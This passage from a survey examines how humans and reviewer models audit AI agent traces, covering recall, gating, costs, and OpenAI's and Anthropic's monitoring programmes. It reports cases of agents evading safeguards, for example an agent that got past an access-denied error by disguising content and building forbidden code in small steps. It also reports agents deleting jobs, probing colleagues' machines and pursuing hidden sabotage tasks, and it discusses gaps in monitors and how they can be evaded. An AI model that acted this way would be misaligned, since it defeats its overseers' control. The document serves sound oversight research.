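Researchers often summarize agreement as kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was (30 − 26)/(40 − 26), or about 0.29. The same two people also judged 60 cases in which the calculator had given a wrong result, and agreed even less about whether the agent had silently replaced it. These samples are small. In the study's remaining human check, one author reviewed 90 hand-picked traces.

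Larger annotation projects show the same tendency. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. In *CodeTracer* (2026) and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators looked for the step that caused a failure. The table gives kappa for every project except *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which uses Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

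| What readers judged | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent completed the task | 0.77 to 0.88 | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* |
| Which step of a coding run caused the failure | 0.73 | *CodeTracer* |
| Which agent in a team caused the failure | 0.72 | *Seeing the Whole Elephant* |
| Which step of a team's run caused the failure | 0.64 | *Seeing the Whole Elephant* |
| Whether the agent verified its work | 0.29 | Adeniji and colleagues |
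| Whether the agent silently replaced a wrong result | 0.17 | Adeniji and colleagues |

The projects used different traces and annotators, so small differences between the rows mean little. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) also found that failures with concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, were easier to judge than failures of thinking. An operator will therefore probably get more consistent answers by asking reviewers whether an agent deleted a machine the user hadn't named than by asking whether it acted responsibly.

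Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee that their labels are accurate. When reviewers rechecked 63 of the *TRAIL* traces, they changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of the steps, but they were checking existing labels instead of labeling the traces from scratch. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found overlapping error categories in that data set and cases where an annotator's explanation contradicted the text it referred to.

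### How errors get past a reader

Length is the most obvious problem. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's study found the agent's record wordy and repetitive, and some didn't open every screenshot that supported a claim. A summary is quicker to read but can hide the step that went wrong.

Mistakes are also hard to see when every step looks sensible. In one task, the agent had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. It searched for prices and did the calculation, but in six of the twelve completed attempts it couldn't find a child's price and estimated one. Only three of the six participants in those attempts noticed the estimate. In the later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

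Readers may also trust the agent's own account. One participant asked for extra items with a pizza order, and the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. The new display in the final study could make this problem worse because it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

People may pay less attention after a run of good work. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but a reviewer of real traces may read hundreds of harmless ones in a row.

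A manager can't easily tell when a reviewer's attention has lapsed. In the same experiment, neither stated confidence nor the amount of typing and mouse movement reliably separated people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. Time spent on the task was a better sign, but a slow reader can still miss an error. To measure human recall, an operator would have to give planted test cases to people as well as to reviewer models.

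### What people do with a model's flags

Harmful traces can be more common among those a reviewer model flags than among all traces. At the invented company from earlier, 1% of all runs were harmful, compared with 25% of flagged runs. This higher rate should weaken the low-prevalence effect for people who review the flagged traces. A flag can also direct them to the suspicious step.

In spring 2026, Anthropic was using automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, such as those that rewarded cheating, and a person had to decide whether each flag was correct. The company disclosed in August that these reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Haste may have contributed, because Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could vet them. The company has begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

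Anthropic didn't disclose how often this happened, and the reviewers were judging training tasks, which may be easier or harder to assess than traces. But the failure resembles the one at Target, where the security team didn't act on the detector's valid alerts. An operator could check for this failure by having a second person read a sample of dismissed flags without knowing the first person's decision.

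The opposite risk is that people approve whatever the model has concluded. The author who reviewed 90 traces in Adeniji's study could see the automatic labels and confirmed all the labels for 67 of the traces in a single step. Some of those confirmations may have been careful, but the procedure made it easy to agree.

One remedy is to make reviewers think through a case for themselves before they accept the model's answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI advice, while explanations of the advice did not. The experiment didn't involve agent traces. An operator could show reviewers which step the model flagged but hide its verdict until they have recorded their own. Hiding the flag completely would waste reviewers' time, because they would no longer know where to look.

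### How much a team can read

Suppose the invented company keeps traces of 9,000 runs a week, or 1,800 per working day, and each reviewer can read for six hours a day. A reviewer model with the recall and false positive rate from the earlier example would flag about 48 traces a day if it read all 1,800. The table shows how many people the company would need at the reading speeds from the studies.

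| Time per trace | Traces per person per day | People needed to read everything | People needed to read the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes, a quick check | 90 | 20 | About half of one person's day |
| 30 minutes, marking every error | 12 | 150 | 4 |
| 110 minutes, with repeated checking | 3 | 550 | 15 |

Reading every run is practical only at the fastest speed, and people who worked at about that speed missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Reading only the flagged runs is feasible, but the model misses some harmful runs and people then miss some of those it flags. Of the 90 harmful runs in a week, the model would flag 60. If people recognized 54% of those, as in the final browsing study, the company would confirm about 32. If they matched the experts' 95%, it would confirm 57. Training people could therefore help this company more than improving the model, which could add at most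 16 confirmed cases if people still recognized only 54%.

At 30 minutes per trace, a very large developer can't have people read even the traces that are flagged. Anthropic's reviewer models flag roughly 100,000 traces each week, which would take 50,000 hours to read at that rate.

The table also assumes that people read as well at the end of the day as at the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of cases and then gets worse, but that pattern is an assumption and was not measured in people. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If reading traces is similarly tiring, 90 a day is too many.

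## Tests of AI models as reviewers and of reading fewer traces

People can read only a small share of traces, so operators usually have a reviewer model read them first. How much harm it finds depends on the model, what the operator shows it and asks it, and how much unrelated text surrounds the evidence.

### Prompts, scores and thresholds

An operator gives the reviewer model a prompt that contains the rules and the trace. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) includes such a prompt for office agents. The model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results, records such as approvals, the action to judge and a list of policies. It must first list the relevant facts, such as who will receive a file and whether anyone approved sending it, without guessing beyond the record. It then gives a verdict, names any policy the action would break and briefly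 explains why. A person reviewing a flagged action can check that explanation against a few lines of the trace.

Many researchers ask the reviewer for a score instead of a yes or no. Pramod and colleagues had the reviewer rate suspicion from 1 to 10 at each point it checked, and they usually averaged five ratings to reduce randomness. They flagged a trace if any rating reached a threshold.

The operator sets the threshold by running the reviewer on harmless traces. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmless traces, 40 score at least 7 and 9 score at least 8. A team that can handle false alarms on 1% of harmless traces would set the threshold at 8. It should then measure recall at that threshold on different traces from the ones it used to choose it. When Pramod and colleagues used separate traces in this way, the share of split-up attacks that their reviewers flagged at the right moment fell by about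 12 percentage points on average.

They also found that recall depended heavily on the question asked. The table shows recall when Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless traces.

| What the reviewer saw | What it judged | Harmful goals split into innocent-looking requests | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
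| The whole trace so far | Whether the tasks add up to something harmful | 95.6% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The whole trace so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Passages that a first call had copied out | The agent's current action | 93.2% | 99.5% |

The reviewer that looked for a harmful plan did best on split-up requests, but on prompt injections it wrongly flagged at least 63% of the harmless traces. This is probably because those traces also contained a malicious instruction, which the agent had ignored. Asking the reviewer about the agent's action instead fixed this with almost no downside. Gemma had also written the agent's part of these traces, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

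With most models, even the reviewers that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of traces in which the agent refused a request as soon as it turned harmful. Those flags could help a team find malicious users, but they waste time if the team is looking for damage.

The operator also has to decide whether to show the reviewer the agent's reasoning, which often contains the clearest evidence. In the OpenAI study of cheating on coding tasks, a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, found that misbehaviour tends to be easier to detect when agents reason at greater length. But *ScopeJudge* (2026) warns that a misaligned agent could mislead the reviewer through its reasoning, and that an outside attacker could do the same through tool results.

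Showing the reviewer less can improve its judgment. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* tested the method in the last row of the table, in which one call copies out relevant passages and another scores them. On one set of sabotaged coding tasks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the reviewer, this method caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best one. In other tests it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

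### Noticing a bad run and finding the bad step

Reviewer models are much better at detecting that something went wrong in a run than at locating where. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 536 artificial traces averaging about 24 steps. The failures were the agents' own mistakes, such as inventing a hotel's address after a lookup failed, and did not result from attacks.

The researchers scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The best model at sorting whole traces into safe and unsafe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 80, while people scored 91. The models then had to find each bad step and name the type of error from a list of twelve. No model in the main comparison reached 37, while people scored 73. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38 with its extended reasoning switched off. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently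 improve their scores.

The scoring was lenient about position, counting a guess within three steps of the right one as correct. Even when the researchers ignored the type of error, the best models scored only about 59, compared with 90 for people. The human scores are probably higher than an ordinary reviewer would achieve, because the evaluators trained with the people who labelled the traces.

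*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) suggests one reason the right step is hard to find. The failed runs in its sample averaged 7.6 errors each, only one of them critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the other errors. A reviewer that reports the first mistake in a trace will therefore often report one that did no lasting damage.

If a model correctly flags a trace but names the wrong step, the error matters less in after-the-fact review than in live supervision, because a person still looks at the trace. But that person may spend half an hour looking for the real problem, or may check the named step, find it harmless and dismiss a valid flag.

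Later reviewers can see an action's consequences, which often help to show that it was a mistake. When Wang and colleagues cut off the unsafe traces right after the first risky action, the best model scored only 64 at telling safe traces from unsafe ones. The mix of safe and unsafe traces also changed, so this score isn't strictly comparable with the one for full traces.

### Harm that no single step reveals

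Sometimes every action in a trace looks normal and only the combination breaks a rule. In one of Cong and colleagues' examples, an agent publishes a promotional update to a product page, which breaks a rule only if the update lacks the required approval. Other cases depend on who receives a message, whether the agent has drifted from the user's request, or facts that become sensitive only when the agent combines them.

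Cong and colleagues built 100 such traces and gave each a harmless twin that ended in the same action. A model that saw only the final action and the policies detected 9% of the violations. When the same model also saw the earlier steps and the relevant records, and was told to work out the facts first, it detected 96% of the violations and correctly passed 94% of the harmless twins.

Access to the earlier steps was not enough by itself. A rule-based check with that access missed 92% of these violations, and GuardAgent, a more capable system that reasons about the trace, missed 39%. The full reviewer also had approval records and sensitivity labels, so an operator that doesn't log these can't expect the same result.

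The traces exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers built them so that the last action would look innocent. It is less clear how often real violations take this form. The researchers also ran their reviewer on four weeks of logs from a company's marketing agent. Judged by outcomes, violations seemed rare, at 8%. By the reviewer's count, 61% of risky runs had an uncorrected violation, such as a campaign draft with internal prices that was about to go to an outside platform. The researchers counted only violations they could reproduce by replaying the action in a sandbox.

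These results are a reason not to sample single exchanges, because doing so would hide most violations of this kind. False alarms are also still a problem. If 1% of runs were harmful, only about one in seven of this reviewer's flags would be right.

### Anthropic's recall tests

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives the most detailed figures from a working review system. The company used Claude Opus 4.6 to review its staff's use of AI agents in two ways. One reviewer read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also read the prompts, which in a long run include the earlier steps.

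The output-only reviewer did well when it had a whole conversation. It flagged all three models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and 96% of conversations from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent pursues a hidden harmful task alongside its official one. Removing direct mentions of the hidden task from the reasoning did not lower the rate (97%). On single invented outputs, recall was only 72%. In some of the missed cases, the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it, which Anthropic would still like to catch. The reviewer flagged 1.2% of ordinary traffic.

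Anthropic compared two versions of the reviewer that also read prompts. The early version gave its verdict immediately, while the version in use in April reasoned first.

| Test | Early version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts that staff made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
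| SHADE-Arena, agent without extended reasoning | 89% | 94% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Successful hidden tasks on the benchmark Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
| Hard cases from the benchmark MonitorBench | 90% | 87% |
| Ordinary traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The April version found more in most tests, but it also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more overall, which an operator could also achieve by lowering a threshold.

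The seven reckless or risky transcripts are probably the best guide to ordinary use, because they came from real work at the company. The reviewer did worse on them than on almost anything else in the table. It caught 5 of the 7, but with so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The invented transcripts give a more precise estimate, but it is less relevant to ordinary use, because a model that writes a scheming agent's part may make the scheming easy to recognize.

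Recall can also collapse when someone deliberately sets out to evade the reviewer.

Anthropic argues that it can tolerate imperfect recall when the damage is recoverable, because a model that misbehaves will probably do so more than once. If a model attacks independently at each of many good opportunities, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%, whatever its rate of attack. Otherwise, it either never attacks or attacks at least twice, which gives the reviewer more than one chance to catch it. With 87% recall and independent misses, two chances would raise the probability of detection to 98%. But reviewers tend to repeat their misses, and a single attack can be enough to cause damage that nobody can reverse.

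### What long traces do to recall

Most of these tests used fairly short transcripts, whereas an agent may work for hours. Anthropic measured the effect of length by adding harmless transcript to its test cases. On the hard MonitorBench cases, the April version's recall fell from 87% to 63% when 200,000 tokens were added before the case, and to 32% when another 200,000 were added after it. The early version's recall fell from 90% to 68% and then to 5%.

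The position of the added text may matter more than the amount. On Anthropic's own test cases, recall was 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens in front. These cases differed from the MonitorBench ones, of which there were only 20, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Anthropic expects less of a problem in practice because its system reads a long run many times as the run progresses, so a harmful step is near the end of the text in at least one reading. Review is harder when an operator waits until a run is over and has the trace read only once.

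Length can also cause false alarms. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, lengthened traces of an agent making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard reviewers gave the harmless traces higher suspicion scores on average than the malicious ones. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix a reviewer that ranks traces in the wrong order. The experiment covers a single task, and Anthropic's reviewer did far better on even longer traces, so the limit isn't universal.

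Reviewer models seem to differ a lot in how well they handle long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results gave no sign of this. The average across all seven declined smoothly, a pattern that no individual model followed. *TRAJDEBUG* likewise reports that seven models became less accurate on average at finding the critical error as traces grew longer. An operator should therefore test its own reviewer by planting known harms at the beginning, middle and end of traces as long as its real ones.

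Splitting a trace into pieces keeps each reading short. But if the approval is missing at step 3 and the agent publishes at step 40, a reviewer that sees only steps 30 to 45 can't spot the violation. Each piece needs at least the user's instruction and a running list of facts from earlier pieces. *Paranoid Monitors* proposes a similar two-stage method that uses a ledger. *FinHarness* (2026), designed for financial agents, instead retrieves at most two earlier steps for each judgment, which keeps the text short but depends on retrieving the right ones.

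Operators can also shorten the trace. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose agent investigates cloud failures in hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps. A few tool calls, such as log searches, return very large results, and shortening those accounted for most of the reduction. The company can now evaluate every run. It has little evidence so far that the evaluations are accurate, though a preliminary manual check found the reported failures plausible.

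Shortening tool results is safer than shortening what the agent wrote, because the agent usually does harm through its own commands and messages. But shortening tool results can still remove the cause of the harm, such as an attacker's instruction in the middle of a long web page.

### The cost per trace

Having a model read a trace costs much less than having a person read it. *MCAIR* (2026) measured about 1,200 tokens per run for judging only the agent's final answer and about 5,000 for judging the full trace, with each call taking one to three seconds. Cong and colleagues' reviewer cost $0.0028 per action. At that price, checking every action in 9,000 runs a week, with 24 actions per run, would cost about $600 a week. By the earlier estimate, a company would need 20 people to give each of those runs even a four-minute check.

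Live supervision costs more than a single later reading because the reviewer has to judge each action before the next one. If it rereads the whole trace every time, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 steps for a 24-step run, instead of 24. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which reduces the difference in cost. However, a single later reading has lower recall on long traces. Reviewing the trace after every tenth step, say, would be a compromise between the two.

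More expensive models aren't always much better reviewers. In *AutoRAS* (2026), models looked for nine types of failure in 100 traces of agents answering knowledge and mathematics questions. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels 96.4% of the time and cost $4.89, GPT-4o-mini agreed 94.9% of the time and cost $0.31, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed 96.2% of the time and cost $0.17. These percentages may overstate how well all three models did, because a model that always answered "no" would also score well if most failure types were absent from most traces.

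*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for harmful actions by coding agents. Claude Opus 4 cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini but caught slightly fewer of these actions (93% compared with 95%). The traces were artificial and cleaner than real logs, and harder cases might show a larger difference between the models.

Some methods are very fast. *MCAIR* uses probes, small classifiers that read an agent's internal activations, and each score took less than a fifth of a millisecond. Only someone who runs the agent's model and records those activations can use probes, so they don't work on ordinary logs.

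### Reading only what a gate selects

At the largest scale, even inexpensive reading becomes expensive in total, so operators may want a gate, a quick filter that selects what the reviewer model reads. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured what a gate saves and what it loses. They designed their system to block actions live but tested it partly on recorded runs, so the results are also relevant to later review.

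The gate is a set of rules. Some match a single action, such as a shell command that fits a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule fires, Claude Sonnet 5.5 classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious, using the task and recent history as context. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

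The researchers started with a generic prompt and one broad rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. Another instance of the model then studied the missed harms and false alarms and proposed new rules and a new prompt. The researchers kept a revision only if it increased

*J* = recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens per run ÷ tokens per run at the start)

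On 80 training runs, the first version had 47.5% recall and a 5% false positive rate, so *J* was 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, recall was 95%, the false positive rate was 7.5% and tokens per run had fallen from 34,300 to 15,700, so *J* was about 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.046 = 0.829. With a weight of 0.1 on token use, cutting tokens from 34,300 to zero would raise *J* as much as gaining 10 percentage points of recall. An operator more worried about missed harm would choose a smaller weight.

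The test on unfamiliar tasks used 149 runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office work in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Of these runs, 81 were unsafe.

| What the reviewer model read | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Actions read per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions that the tuned gate selected | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |
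| Actions that the untuned gate selected | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |

The tuned gate cut tokens by 69% and reduced detected runs from 66 to 59. The untuned gate still used 71% of the tokens but produced less than half the detections. Skipped actions probably don't explain all of that loss, since the reviewer still read four out of five actions. The reviewer also seems to have used the generic prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of skipping actions.

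Full reading caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log recorded only as element numbers, so no rule could match on what the agent had clicked. The others were a software upgrade, a command outside the gate's keyword list and a final report that no rule covered. In the remaining five runs, the reviewer read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly or gave fewer than three suspicious verdicts.

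The three-verdict rule favours full reading because a reviewer that sees more actions has more chances to flag something as suspicious. If only malicious verdicts had counted, full reading would have detected 61.7% of unsafe runs and the tuned gate 63.0%.

Safety filters run by the reviewer model's provider blocked some of the traces, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection, which makes the results less solid than they look. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 rested on a refusal alone. Without them, its recall could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the word "silently" in the task triggered the filter. Treating a refusal as a flag is sensible because harmful traces caused most of the refusals, but an operator can't learn from a refusal what the agent did.

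The tuned gate's false positive rate was also unstable, at 5.9% in the final test but 24.2% on a separate set of 74 runs, where the untuned version had 12.1%. This rate matters when people can't check every flag. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful and people can check 300 randomly chosen flags. With full reading, the model would flag about 82 harmful and 1,170 harmless runs, and people would see about 20 of the harmful ones. The tuned gate would flag fewer harmful runs, about 73, but only about 580 harmless ones, so people would see about 33 harmful runs. At a false positive rate of 24.2%, however, they would see only about 9.

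The researchers also ran the tuned system on two simulated attacks against teams of agents. It caught all ten runs of each attack and raised no false alarms on ten harmless runs, while using more than 80% fewer tokens than full reading. With only ten harmless runs, the true false positive rate could still be about a quarter.

### Cheap screens that fail

A gate should only decide what the reviewer reads and leave the verdict to the reviewer. Felicia and colleagues tested a system that first checked steps against 847 text patterns. It judged a step safe or harmful from the patterns alone when the result seemed clear, and sent only uncertain steps to GPT-4.1-mini.

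| Method | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Patterns first, then the model on uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| The model on every step | 95.4% | 5.6% |

The combination was worse than the model alone on both measures. The patterns often matched ordinary code, and the model could not overrule those matches. If 8.1% of runs were harmful, as in the researchers' larger data set, 60% of the model's flags would be right, compared with 13% for the combination and 9% for the patterns alone.

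Ready-made safety filters may not work as a first screen either. Wang and colleagues tried several on their traces, using the filters' standard prompts. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma, built mainly to check chat messages, missed the great majority of unsafe traces. The AgentDoG models, which are built for agents, flagged too many safe traces as unsafe. A screen that sends almost every trace on for full review misses few unsafe ones but doesn't reduce the reviewing much.

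*FinHarness* uses AI models to review every step. A cheap model reads most steps, and a stronger one takes over when recent steps have had high risk scores. The cheap model can still miss a harm. Cong and colleagues suggest checking actions with outside effects before they happen and reviewing low-risk internal ones later or by sampling.

### Why the gate sets the ceiling

If the gate rejects a harmful run, no later stage can recover it. The share of harmful runs that a system finally confirms is a product:

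share confirmed = (share the gate selects) × (share of those the reviewer flags) × (share of those later filters keep) × (share of those people recognize)

Suppose a gate selects 90 of 100 harmful runs for review. If the reviewer flags 87% of these, a second filter keeps 80% of the flags, and people recognize 95% of what reaches them, the system confirms about 60. Even if the last three stages were perfect, the system would confirm only 90. An operator whose gate misses half of the harmful runs would therefore gain little from a better reviewer model.

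A gate causes fewer extra misses than this suggests if it mostly rejects runs that the reviewer would have missed anyway. That isn't always the case, since the same model had caught all five of Zhang and colleagues' skipped runs when it read everything.

Later filters can discard harmful runs in the same way. Anthropic's second stage removes 95% of the first reviewer's flags. When the company mixed the five transcripts from its internal exercise into a day's traffic, four remained after filtering. It has not run a similar test for the output-only reviewer's flags, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall. In two real incidents, an agent accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first reviewer flagged both, but neither reached a person through the system, probably because the second stage focuses on more catastrophic risks.

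An operator with several gates can divide the misses it will accept among them. For 95% recall overall, two gates could each pass 97.5% of harmful runs, or one could pass 99% and the other 96%. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) tested this on gates that predict, at several points during a run, whether an agent will fail its task. Allowing more misses where the predictions were most useful saved more computation than a single gate or an even split in all 24 comparisons. Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target. But the method needs many labelled failures for calibration, and an operator may have only a few confirmed harmful runs.

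To find the gate's misses, an operator can send planted test cases through it and have a strong reviewer read a random sample of what it rejects. It also helps to let the gate pass along anything it can't interpret, such as a click on an unnamed button.

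## Review programmes at AI developers and surveys of real traces

Every day, OpenAI and Anthropic review what their own staff's agents have done, and both have published figures on these reviews. OpenAI has a strong model read nearly every coding session soon after it ends. Anthropic reviews a sample of traffic, and the sampling rate depends on the kind of traffic.

### OpenAI's review of its coding agents

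In March 2026, OpenAI described its system for monitoring internal coding agents, which can reach some company systems and read the code behind the safeguards that restrict them. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a reviewer model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls, their results and the agent's reasoning, and assigns a category and a severity level. People see only the interactions that look suspicious.

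The 30 minutes start when the session ends. If an agent deletes a machine one hour into a ten-hour session, the review may come nine and a half hours later, and a person still has to read the flag. OpenAI acknowledged that a faster review would be more useful for security and could eventually lead to checks before an action.

In five months the model read tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. Assuming a total of at least 20 million traces, there was at most one moderate alert per 20,000 traces. The alerts averaged about 46 a week, few enough for people to investigate each one.

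The model flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, plus others that might have gone unnoticed. In principle this is a good test of recall, because the reports come from outside the review system. If employees had reported 30 cases and the model had flagged all 30, the rule of thumb for clean samples would put its miss rate below about 10%, but only for the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice. GovAI objects that the result is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious cases, which a reviewer model would also find easy.

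OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the reviewer model misses in real traffic. The reviewer got everything right in a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several respects.

In one case found by the review, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled forbidden code in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong, before it switched to a method that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, after which similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. An airline would call such an incident a precursor, and half an hour later is soon enough to review it.

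OpenAI put the share of traffic outside this system at less than 0.1%, mostly from unusual or local setups. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks that staff from METR and the safety organization Redwood Research spent inside the company. These outside researchers later estimated that the system covered roughly 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic they considered, which leaves 6% to 25% outside it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

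The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's covered standard coding deployments in March and the outside estimate covered agent traffic more broadly in July. But an operator who relied on the smaller gap could underestimate the unread traffic by a factor of 60 or more. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise. It has told METR that it has since fixed the weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

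### What OpenAI has changed since

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI tested the monitor that can pause the model's runs. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

One of those misses was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine. It timed out and so did no damage, but the agent was arguably as careless as the one in the cleanup job, so a severity grade based on the outcome may understate the problem. In another miss, the agent logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to reach colleagues' machines, without a good reason. The replays are also an imperfect test, since a model may not attempt the same thing twice.

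OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the system had by late October: probes that read a model's internal activations, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end. If the probes decide what the reviewer model reads, they limit recall because the reviewer model never sees the cases they miss.

OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a model once somebody decides to. *Control Room* describes a central system, connected to every research job that runs a model, that can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds start only after the decision, so the total delay still depends mostly on how soon a reviewer reads the trace and how long people take to decide.

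OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, combines monitoring with sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the plan, says that training now runs without an internet connection, and that a job now stops automatically, without waiting for a person, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. Live supervision makes sense here because a model that gets online during training could do things nobody can reverse.

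Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in August.

### What Anthropic reads

In April 2026 Anthropic published sampling rates for two of its reviewers, one that reads only outputs and one that also reads prompts. Both reviewers cover most of the company's staff.

| Traffic | Output-only reviewer | Reviewer that also reads prompts |
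|---|---|---|
| The most common agent software | Every output with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent takes an action |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the output-only reviewer flags | | 100% |

Sampling 25% of actions covers most of a long run, because the reviewer reads each sampled action together with the conversation before it. If the sample includes action 8, the reviewer sees actions 1 to 8. An action goes unread only if the sample includes neither that action nor any later one. The chance of that is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, for an action with nine more after it, and 75% for the last action in the run.

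On average, this reviewer doesn't read the last three actions of a long run. It would see about 87% of the actions in a run of 24, but only about 54% in a run of five. This gap matters because agents often publish, send or merge their work at the end of a run. The output-only reviewer covers much of this gap because it reads every output with extended reasoning and passes on whatever it flags, but it doesn't see the instruction. In OpenAI's cleanup job, such a reviewer would have caught the mistake only if the agent's own text had mentioned that the machines were the wrong ones.

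Agents on less common software get far less attention. If one of them takes 24 actions, the reviewer with access to prompts has only a 5% chance of reading any part of the run. If all 24 outputs include extended reasoning, the output-only reviewer has a 71% chance of reading at least one, but only a 5% chance of reading the one that matters. The extra 0.02%, or one exchange in 5,000, is too small to find individual harms, but it is the only way traffic from less common software with no sign of tool use can be selected.

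The system doesn't cover training or most evaluations. Training has its own monitors, and Anthropic logs all training runs and most evaluation runs, so it can search the logs afterwards.

Anthropic also knew of gaps in the monitoring that a model could in principle predict, and of simple ways to switch it off. It withheld the details to keep them out of future training data. When it asked its models to guess the system's main weaknesses, they didn't name these. Anthropic concludes that the gaps are more like a fixed reduction in recall than a weakness a model would exploit, which in effect assumes that any misbehaviour is no more common in the gaps than elsewhere.

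That assumption may be reasonable for a model that doesn't know where the gaps are, but it offers little protection against one that does. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards rely heavily on secrecy and would work less well if a competent adversary put instructions for evading them into the model's training data. The assumption also covers only deliberate evasion, and careless agents can be concentrated in a gap by accident. For example, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging started the agents that deleted other people's jobs.

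### From a flag to a person

Anthropic's reviewers flag more traces than people can read, so software filters the flags. It removes common kinds of false alarm, summarizes the remaining traces, and then summarizes those summaries to bring out the most worrying actions. In April, about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher this way, and people read around 50 traces.

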